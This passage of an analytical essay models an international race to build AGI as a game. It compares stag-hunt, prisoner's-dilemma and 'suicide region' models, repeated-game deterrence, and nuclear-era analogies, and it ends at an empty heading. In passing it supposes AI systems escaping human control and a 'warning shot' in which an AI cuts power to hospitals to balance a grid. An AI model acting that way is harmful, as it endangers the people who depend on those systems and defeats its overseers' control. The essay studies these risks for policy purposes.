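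In this model, the danger depends only on whether the winner rushed, so a country that holds back alone still reduces the risk, because nothing goes wrong if it wins. In the RAND model, by contrast, both countries suffer the loss c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. If losing control is bad enough, pausing is therefore the better choice here even against a rival that races, which is impossible in the RAND model.

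Roussel and colleagues find four cases. The examples below apply their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part. The harm from losing control is given as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Case | Starting position | Cost of losing control | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Even | 1 | Both race |
| Trust | Even | 3 | Both pause, or both race |
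| Safe Harmony | Even | 10 | Both pause |
| Subversion | Frontrunner has an 88 percent chance at equal pace | 3 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |

The Trust case is a stag hunt, and the Preemption case includes the prisoner's dilemma. For evenly matched countries, the boundaries between cases are at costs of about 1.6 and 8.9.

Subversion has no counterpart in the models with equal players. If both countries pause, the laggard has only a 12 percent chance of winning. Racing raises that chance to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15, even after accounting for the risk of disaster. The frontrunner would like to prevent this but has no good way to. If it pauses, it wins 62 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.45. If it races too, its chance of winning returns to 88 percent, but a win by either country can then lead to disaster, and its expected payoff drops to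 0.30. The frontrunner therefore pauses while the laggard races.

This complicates a common argument for staying ahead. Rendall and colleagues report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States compete fiercely so that it could later use part of its lead to improve safety. In the Subversion case, the frontrunner uses its lead this way, and its caution gives the laggard an opening. Yet a lead doesn't always prevent restraint on both sides. With the same lead and a cost of 4 instead of 3, the laggard would pause too.

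Smaller prizes and greater uncertainty both make pausing more attractive. Uncertainty has this effect because a country that isn't confident of winning has less reason to race. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of technological uncertainty, the cost at which evenly matched countries can sustain a joint pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Many writers still think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length two people whose arguments it interprets this way. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind permanently, and that any arms control deal would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI is the same act as firing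 it. On Ash's account, a country that kept an agreement not to build AGI would have nothing to retaliate with if a rival built it in secret. Ash thinks deterrence could work only for people who put the chance of doom well above 50 percent. The post argues in reply that the threshold is that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

A country may race because it wants the lead even if its rival holds back, or because it fears what will happen if its rival does not. Fear is present in both games, but only the desire for a lead over a cooperative rival makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner describes both motives when he writes of "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)", but much other writing describes only fear. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma because each country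 accelerates to avoid becoming the other's victim, though restraint would make both safer. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, as does the claim in a Lowy Institute article that states will race toward likely catastrophe because certain defeat seems worse.

The American Enterprise Institute's objection to a moratorium, which Roussel and colleagues discuss, has the same limitation. In September 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The next month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The American Enterprise Institute cited Alibaba's plan and warned that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. That may well be true, but stopping alone is a mistake in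 a stag hunt too, so the objection doesn't show which game the race is.

In practice, fear may be enough to keep a race going. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. If two governments in a stag hunt never come to trust each other, they will behave as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

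The evidence for a prisoner's dilemma is stronger where a lead is valuable and the shared danger is limited. In one *GT-HarmBench* scenario, a defense minister negotiates with a rival over limits on drones that kill without human confirmation. The minister would rather accelerate while the rival respects the limits than have both sides hold back, because accelerating alone would bring a decisive edge in the air, strong deterrence and prestige. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

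A leader may also see a larger prize for themselves than for their country. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thought this way might set W high enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma even if the chance of doom were substantial.

### How firm the results are

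In a 2023 article for Time, Grace listed several things that could change the game, including how much going slower improves safety and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The RAND model treats one accelerating country as at least as dangerous as two. If instead one causes a harm of 1 and two cause a harm of 4, the payoff is 7.4 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 2.6 for restraint alone and 2 for racing together. Racing together is now the worst outcome, which makes the game Chicken. Abraham and colleagues list this change among possible extensions, although they consider Chicken unrealistic under their assumptions.

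They also assume that both countries have the same information and judge the danger alike. If one country puts c at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the less worried country will accelerate whatever its rival does. If the more worried country knows this, it does best to accelerate too, which by its own estimate gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 0.6. One country that is less worried is therefore enough to start a race. New evidence about the danger might help, but inspections would not, because the less worried country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

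Leaders' beliefs therefore matter a great deal, but none of the models measures them. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that year at Bletchley Park in England, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows concern, but not whether any government would rather pause together than win alone. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would share human aims. Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium at present. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, likewise separates whether the right conditions exist today from whether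 they could exist.

Restraint is harder with more than two players. If one accelerating country is enough to endanger all the others, each must trust all its rivals at once. In the RAND example with a cost of 3, a country needed to be 80 percent sure of its rival, so a 90 percent chance that a single rival would hold back was enough. With three such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 73 percent. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and find that in a large enough market they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

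The two sides in this debate disagree about payoffs and beliefs, but both games are the classical ones that Jervis used. Even Subversion, where the two countries rank the outcomes differently, is among the 78 games that Rapoport and Guyer listed. People have also had to weigh victory against a shared disaster before. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that the chance was small, but the LessWrong post points out that a high enough chance would have made an agreement not to build the bomb a stag hunt. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. This goes further than a stag hunt, because it means holding back even if the other side does not.

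## Does a catastrophe that strikes every side change the game?

An AI system that escaped human control could ruin every country, including the one that built it. Some researchers argue that this makes an AI race fundamentally different from older rivalries, because a country gains nothing by holding back if it will suffer as much from a rival's disaster as from its own. The argument is stated mathematically, so one can check which assumptions produce the result.

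### Trading safety for speed

Many later models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

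Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all the teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, complete enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 0.5, and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

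| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information about capabilities also raises the risk, a finding that later models re-examine. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then counts for more than risk-taking.

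In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy, since both are worth 0. A team that expects to lose to such an enemy therefore risks nothing by gambling. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, but leave them out of the model. The model also cannot represent a team that hates its rival completely but would still much rather lose to it than see everyone die. Roussel and colleagues allow for such a team, and say this partly explains why their model has the Trust and Subversion cases, which the earlier model lacks. In their model, a worse disaster makes restraint more attractive.

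### Why the cost of a disaster can drop out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that even an existential danger need not restrain countries racing to AGI. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, gives the mathematics behind this claim, starting from real options theory, the part of finance that studies when to make an investment that cannot be undone. Under this theory, waiting is usually best when the outcome is very uncertain. Even companies racing for a patent may all hold off, because a company that waits can learn from a rival's failure without paying for it. Yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan argues that they do so because waiting would not protect either country from a global disaster caused by the other's AI.

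The model has two players, a leader that deploys AGI first and a follower that does not. V is the value of AGI, I is what the leader invests, and S is the follower's share of the value. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each side loses D.

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a country compares leading with following, it subtracts one line from the other, and D disappears:

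Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

Suppose V is 6, π is 0.5, D is 10, I is 1 and S is 0, so the winner takes everything. Leading gives 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and following gives −5. A country that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though its expected payoff is negative. If D doubles to 20, leading gives −8 and following gives −10. Both payoffs are much worse, but leading is still better by 2.

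Tan calculates how valuable AGI must be before a country would deploy it, which depends on what the country compares deployment with. Tan also gives a threshold for a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate and D is the damage from retaliation.

| Threshold | Value of V above which | Formula | With the numbers above |
|---|---|---|---|
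| Preemption | Leading is better than following | I / ((1 − 2S)π) | 2 |
| Survival | Leading is better than 0 | (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π) | 12 |
| Social | The two sides together gain | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | 22 |
| Nuclear | Striking first is better than peace | (I + (1 − π)D) / π | 12 |

Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds, 2 to 12 in this example, the "suicide region". Its width, the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, is 10 here and would be 20 if D were 20. (The paper's Proposition 3 subtracts them in the opposite order, but the accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.) A worse disaster thus widens the range of values at which countries deploy AI against their own interests. Even a country that waited for the survival threshold would deploy earlier than is best for both countries together, because it would ignore the harm to its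 rival.

Racing in this model still requires some hope of success. Leading is better than following only if πV is greater than I, which in the example means π must be above one-sixth. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing, uses the similar phrase "suicide race" but contrasts it with an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. In Tan's example, the leader ends up better off than the follower on average, which is why countries race.

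Tan concludes that mutual assured destruction cannot work for AGI, because the threshold for a nuclear first strike rises with D while the preemption threshold does not. In a Lowy Institute article for policy readers, Tan writes that mutual destruction has become "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

### If both sides can wait

When S is 0, Tan's nuclear threshold has the same formula as the survival threshold for AGI. Tan compares a nuclear first strike with peace, which gives a country 0, but compares deploying AGI with letting a rival deploy it, which gives the country −5. The two cases therefore seem different because Tan assumes that waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear case but not in the AGI case.

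Both cases should allow for both possibilities. Suppose two countries can each wait or race to deploy AGI, and each gets 0 if both wait. If both race, assume each is equally likely to deploy first and only the leader incurs I, so each can expect −4, the average of −3 and −5.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| A races | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This game is a stag hunt. A country that expects its rival to race will race too, as Tan predicts, because racing yields −4 and waiting yields −5. If it expects its rival to wait, it will also wait, because waiting yields 0 and racing yields −3. It should wait if it is more than 25 percent sure that its rival will.

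The result does not depend on these numbers. Inside the suicide region, leading is better than following but worse than 0. If both countries can wait and get 0, mutual waiting is the best outcome, followed by racing alone, racing together and waiting alone. This ranking defines a stag hunt, so every point in Tan's suicide region is a stag hunt once mutual waiting is possible.

This reconciles Tan with the models in which a worse disaster favors restraint. If the rival is going to race, a disaster may happen whatever a country does, so the harm it would cause doesn't affect the decision. If the rival is going to wait, the danger comes only from the country's own racing, so the full harm weighs against racing. In the example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when D is between 2 and 4 and a stag hunt when D is above 4. When D is 20, a country needs to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival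 will wait for waiting to be the better choice. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues has the same structure.

Nuclear strategy can also produce Tan's result. A country certain of an imminent nuclear attack could not avoid war by waiting, so it would compare striking first with being struck, and any harm that both choices brought would not affect its decision. Nuclear weapons differ from Tan's race because submarines and bombers would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. A column published by the operations research society INFORMS (2017) shows the effect with a simple table in which both sides get 0 if neither launches and −10 if one or both do. Even a country that expects an attack then gains nothing by launching first. In Tan's race, by contrast, the leader keeps a chance at the whole prize. Tan's conclusion therefore depends more on the value of going first than on the disaster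 striking both sides.

The remaining disagreement is about whether two countries can wait at the same time. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a stag hunt, both countries can wait without any change in the payoffs, but each needs good evidence that the other is waiting. As evidence for the suicide region, Tan points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. Two countries that distrusted each other in a stag hunt would also have sped up, as would two governments that did not believe the warnings, so the speedup doesn't show which account is right.

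### When one side thinks it is safer

D drops out only if the leader's and the follower's AI would be equally safe, but many developers think their own would be safer than a rival's. Tan notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for staying at the frontier to gain influence over the industry's safety standards, and that Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

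Let π_self be a country's estimate of its own chance of building a safe AI and π_rival its estimate of its rival's. When S is 0, the advantage of leading becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a country puts its own chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.3, its expected loss from following rises from 5 to 7, and the advantage of leading rises from 2 to 4. If D doubles, the advantage rises to 6. With a gap of only 10 percentage points and D at 10, the preemption threshold falls to 0. The country would then deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. The people most worried about a disaster may therefore have the strongest reason to race. Each country can believe that its own AI is safer, although they cannot both be right.

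The saviour premium makes a stag hunt harder to solve, but it does not turn it into a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with estimates of 0.5 and 0.3, racing alone still gives −3, which is worse than the 0 from mutual waiting. If both sides see themselves and their rivals this way, each needs to be 40 percent sure that the other will wait before it waits too, up from 25 percent. A worse disaster lowers this threshold, but never below one-sixth. When the sides seem equally safe, the threshold can fall almost to zero.

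The formula can also favor restraint. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AI rises with the time spent on safety research, at a diminishing rate. Suppose a rival that no longer feared being overtaken would spend about 2.3 times as long on this research, raising its chance of a safe AI from 0.5 to 0.8. Following such a rival would give a payoff of −2, which is better than the −3 from leading. Tan's main result therefore assumes that a country's restraint would not make its rival any more careful. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint can be the better choice even against a racing rival, because a country that pauses may still win.

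Tan's argument and the stag hunt also imply different effects for a "warning shot", a limited disaster such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid. Tan expects it to do little by itself. If it persuades everyone that D is higher, D still drops out, and countries that think they are safer will race faster. In the stag hunt, the same news means each country needs less trust in its rival to be willing to wait. A joint slowdown after a warning shot, without new penalties or sharing of the gains, would count against Tan's view. A faster race would be weaker evidence for it, because distrust could also speed up the race in a stag hunt.

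### Making the leader pay, or sharing the prize

Tan thinks the payoffs have to change, so the remedies act on them directly. One makes the leader bear a cost that the follower does not. Before deploying AGI, a developer would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would lose that money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. It would lose the money whether or not a disaster followed, because nobody could collect after an extinction. Tan calculates that this private liability should equal 2D, to cover the harm to both sides. In the numerical example, a liability of 20 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 22, which equals the social threshold.

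Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold, and the rule may be more practical for serious but survivable accidents. In a race between states, however, there is no authority above the United States and China to hold the deposit. Herz's 1950 account of the security dilemma started from the same lack of a higher authority. A state might also decide that dominance was worth losing the money.

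Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the gains. It builds on the "windfall clause", a proposal from 2020 for distributing very large profits from AI. The follower's share needed to bring the preemption threshold up to the social one is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 5/11, or about 45 percent, in the example. If the two sides split the gains equally, neither has any reason to hurry, however valuable AGI is. Tan suggests erring on the generous side, because waiting too long costs only delayed benefits. Sharing would weaken the motive to race more directly than a fine. But Tan also assumes that the winner would dominate its rival completely, and a winner that powerful could refuse to share. The treaty would need some way to hold it to its promise.

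According to Tan, any race, not only one over AI, can have a suicide region if the prize goes mainly to the first to finish and failure harms everyone. Tan's examples are autonomous weapons, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and weapons in space.

### Earlier fears of shared ruin

People feared a disaster of this kind during the Second World War. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set the atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton. Compton's remark about preferring slavery under the Nazis comes from an interview published in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided at the time that they had to press on, because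 German scientists might be building a bomb too, and work out the risk as they went.

Accounts differ on the risk they would accept. Nautilus reports that Compton set the limit at three in a million, while Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, puts it at slightly less than one in three million. Both figures come from the same 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the air. He told Horgan that his calculations had quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer of this. A 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, explains that any such fire would lose energy as radiation faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it.

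The decision to press on fits Tan's argument, since the Americans feared that stopping would only leave Germany to take the same risk. But it is a weak test, because the physicists soon had good reason to think there was no danger. The danger also depended on the laws of physics, which were the same for both sides and did not change if either side hurried. In Germany, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on forever and got no clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea. But the Germans put little effort into a bomb because their scientists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, not because of this danger.

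The hydrogen bomb is a better example of people going ahead despite a danger they took seriously. Bethe thought it was a terrible thing but worked on it during the war because he assumed German scientists would have had the same idea. In 1949 a government advisory committee under Oppenheimer advised against developing it, judging that the extreme danger to mankind "wholly outweighs any military advantage" (quoted in Sagan 1983, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*). The United States tested one in 1952. This too is consistent with both Tan's model and a stag hunt between countries that did not trust each other.

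Nuclear winter is the closest parallel to Tan's model. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, including the attacker's. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argue that an attack by either Russia or the United States could therefore be suicidal. They find that even a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs could push temperatures below those of the Little Ice Age. Together, those bombs would have about 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's nuclear arsenal.

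This disaster would reach the attacker even if nobody retaliated. The Harvard Crimson concluded that neither superpower needed an arsenal large enough to survive a first strike, and quoted Sagan's remark that the attacked nation "need not lift a finger" for retribution to follow. The catastrophe strikes both sides, as in Tan's model, yet these writers expected it to prevent an attack because they were comparing an attack with peace. A country convinced that its rival was about to launch would have had less reason to be deterred, because it expected the smoke whether or not it attacked.

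Nuclear winter does not show how much a shared danger restrains governments in practice. In a 2006 article, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States might soon be able to disarm Russia or China in a surprise attack with a reasonable chance of success. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon criticized the article for overlooking nuclear winter, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2009). The size of the effect was also in doubt in the 1980s, and *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites a March 1986 report by the U.S. General Accounting Office on the uncertainties. Both superpowers already had a secure second strike by the time Sagan was writing, so either fear of retaliation or fear of nuclear winter could explain why neither attacked.

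## What follows if the first to win can end the race for good?

Threats of later retaliation fail if the winner of an AI race gains a decisive advantage, because the loser can no longer retaliate. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats such an advantage as what makes AI competition a race. Countries also compete over economic growth, but that competition has no end point, and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

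### Why repetition helps

Retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is one case of the folk theorem. Under that theorem, if the players are patient and nobody knows which round will be the last, any possible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself can result from an equilibrium.

In the version used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round, mutual defection gives each 2, and a player who exploits the other gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. A player can guarantee itself 2 by always defecting. Both players average more than that if they always cooperate, or if one always cooperates and the other defects every fifth round, which gives them 2.6 and 3.2 respectively. The theorem shows only that such deals are possible, and constant defection is also an equilibrium.

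Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both will defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither gains by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A prize that ends the contest does similar damage even when nobody knows the date. Let d again be the chance that each round is followed by another, and let e be the chance that a player who defects alone wins outright and then gets 4 a round for as long as the game would have lasted. Otherwise both defect from then on. The threat of retaliation now works only if

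d ≥ 1 / (2(1 − e)).

When e is 0, d must be at least one half, as before. When e is one quarter, d must be at least two-thirds. When e is one half or more, no amount of patience is enough.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Even the prospect of meeting every day for years doesn't help, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. Fearon doubted that such pure cases were common between states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed, and they had already lived in peace with the same weapons.

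### A repeated race to AGI

Abraham and colleagues added a final prize to a repeated version of their RAND model. In each round, two countries either keep a baseline pace or accelerate. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, both countries collect the returns from ordinary AI progress, and they play again. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the race ends.

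Suppose first that each country picks one pace and sticks to it. Let C be what a country earns per round before AGI if both hold back, and F what it earns if it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The bracketed term is the temptation to accelerate in the one-shot game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 1), it equals 1.4.

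| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | C must exceed F by more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 5.6 |

A slight advantage in the returns before AGI arrives is therefore enough to favor restraint when AGI is far off, but those returns hardly matter when it is close. It is also not obvious that they favor restraint, because a country that accelerates alone may well sell better products in the meantime, which would make F larger than C.

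Retaliation makes restraint easier. Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, and suppose ordinary returns are the same whatever they do. Holding back is worth 6. A country that breaks the agreement gets 7.4 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't arrive, the rival accelerates too, and the country can expect only 5. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 7.4 − 2.4p, which is less than 6 when p is above about 58 percent. The general condition, when ordinary returns are equal, is

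c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The one-shot game had the same condition without the factor 1 − p. The threat of retaliation thus reduces the temptation to cheat to what can be gained before the rival can respond.

A "round" is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in any year and each side would detect cheating within a year, p is 70 percent and restraint can hold. If detection takes two years, p falls to 49 percent and restraint fails. Abraham and colleagues keep p constant but note that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If both countries expect p to fall below the critical level and stay there, they are in much the same position as players who know which round is last, and restraint can unravel long before AGI is near. In the model, AGI is also equally likely to arrive whether or not anyone accelerates.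 If accelerating brings AGI sooner, a cheater has a better chance of finishing before the other side responds.

### Sudden shifts in power

A side that expects to lose a race for a final prize may also consider using force while it still can. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so Fearon asks why rational states do not agree on a division that both would prefer to fighting. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will have reason to break it later and cannot bind itself now.

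A rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might prevent an attack today. But once it is strong, it will have reason to demand more, and no authority can hold it to its word. The declining state may therefore attack first, more because it fears the peace it would later have to accept than because it fears a later attack. Before 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's military power was growing. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone would have known that no one could enforce the promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

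In Fearon's argument, both sides understand each other perfectly, and neither is set on conquest. In the usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, states fear each other because they are unsure of each other's motives. An AI race for a final prize might therefore not be a typical security dilemma, but it could still be a problem that political scientists described long ago.

A simple example shows when the problem leads to war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period gives the winner the whole prize in both. The letter p now stands for the declining state's chance of winning a war today. By the second period, its chance will have fallen to p − Δ. Fighting now is worth 2p. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, or 1. In the second, the rising state will offer it only what it could expect from fighting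 then, which is p − Δ. The declining state fights if 2p is greater than 1 + p − Δ, or in other words if

p + Δ > 1.

| p | Δ | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | War |

If war destroys 5 percent of the prize, fighting in the second case is worth 1.14 to the declining state and 0.76 to the rising one. Both would be better off with a deal that gave them 1.2 and 0.8. But the rising state would have to hand over 0.2 in the second period, when the declining state could win only 0.095 by fighting, so nobody would believe the offer. If war destroyed 10 percent, waiting would be slightly better for the declining state than fighting, and the peace would hold.

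Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. In each case, war follows when one side's power is about to grow, in a single step, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose the contest has no set end, the states are very patient, and war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake. A shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning then brings war. Slow change is much safer, as Powell shows with an earlier model of Fearon's in which a state gives up land bit by bit and grows weaker with each concession, but never fights because each step changes the odds only slightly. War becomes possible if one of the concessions is a mountain pass or a river that changes the odds sharply in one step.

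A decisive advantage would be the most extreme shift in power, because it would leave the loser no later chance of winning. In the two-period example, a state that expected this would fight if it had a better than even chance of winning today. If the prize lasted ten periods instead of two, a chance above 10 percent would be enough, because waiting would bring at most one good period and then nothing. But if the war destroyed 90 percent of everything, even a state with a 60 percent chance of winning would wait. Preventive action against an AI project might do less damage than war, since sabotage could delay a rival without an invasion.

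### How large a lead must be

A rivalry can reach a stable end even when the winner could eliminate the loser. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) objects that the repeated prisoner's dilemma represents arms races poorly because weapons never accumulate in it and nobody can use them. In Fearon's model, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds, and ends the game, if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender.

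If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If winning takes a three-to-one advantage (m = 3), they stop at one unit each, because an extra unit gives an advantage of only two to one. If m is 2, they stop at two units each, and if m is 1.1, they stop at eleven. As m approaches 1, the stopping point grows without limit. In a richer version of the model, the states may fight at the start if they expect the buildup to cost too much.

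The stopping point also depends on how much a state can build before its rival reacts. If a state could add five units unnoticed instead of one, the stopping point for m = 2 would rise from two units each to six. A final prize is therefore most dangerous when a small lead is enough to win and a side can gain it quickly and in secret. For AI, the important quantities are how far ahead a side must be to have a decisive advantage and how far ahead it can get before others catch up or respond.

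### The hydrogen bomb and the nuclear monopoly

The belief that a race can have a final prize is older than AI. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super". Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, traced the debate to a memorandum he had sent to his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission after Truman announced the Soviet test. Jervis quotes the program's advocates: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to.

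The government's scientific advisers unanimously opposed the program. Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, warned that the only limit on the bomb's power would be the difficulty of delivering it. According to Jervis, the dispute was about whether the country could safely wait and then respond, the same question that had divided Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars.

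The United States tested first, in 1952, but its lead did not end the contest, and the Soviet Union had a true hydrogen bomb by 1955. The physicist Herbert York later judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the advisers had been basically right. The case doesn't show what would have happened if the Soviet Union had been first by several years, as the advocates feared.

The atomic monopoly is a better test, because from 1945 to 1949 only one country had the most powerful weapon in the world. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948, and York recalls that communists took power in Czechoslovakia that year and in China the next. It ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. After the test, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the chemist Irving Langmuir had predicted in early 1946 that the Soviet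 Union would begin making atomic bombs within about three years. It added that military intelligence seemed not to have had the same foresight.

By Fearon's reasoning, the approaching end of its atomic monopoly gave the United States a reason to attack while it was ahead, but it did not attack. A large shift in power is therefore not enough to cause war if the war would be destructive and its outcome uncertain. Someone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage can reply that the monopoly was a lead in only one weapon. Owning an atomic bomb did not speed up the design of the next one, and the bomb could not run a government or find every Soviet military base.

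### Would AI give a decisive advantage?

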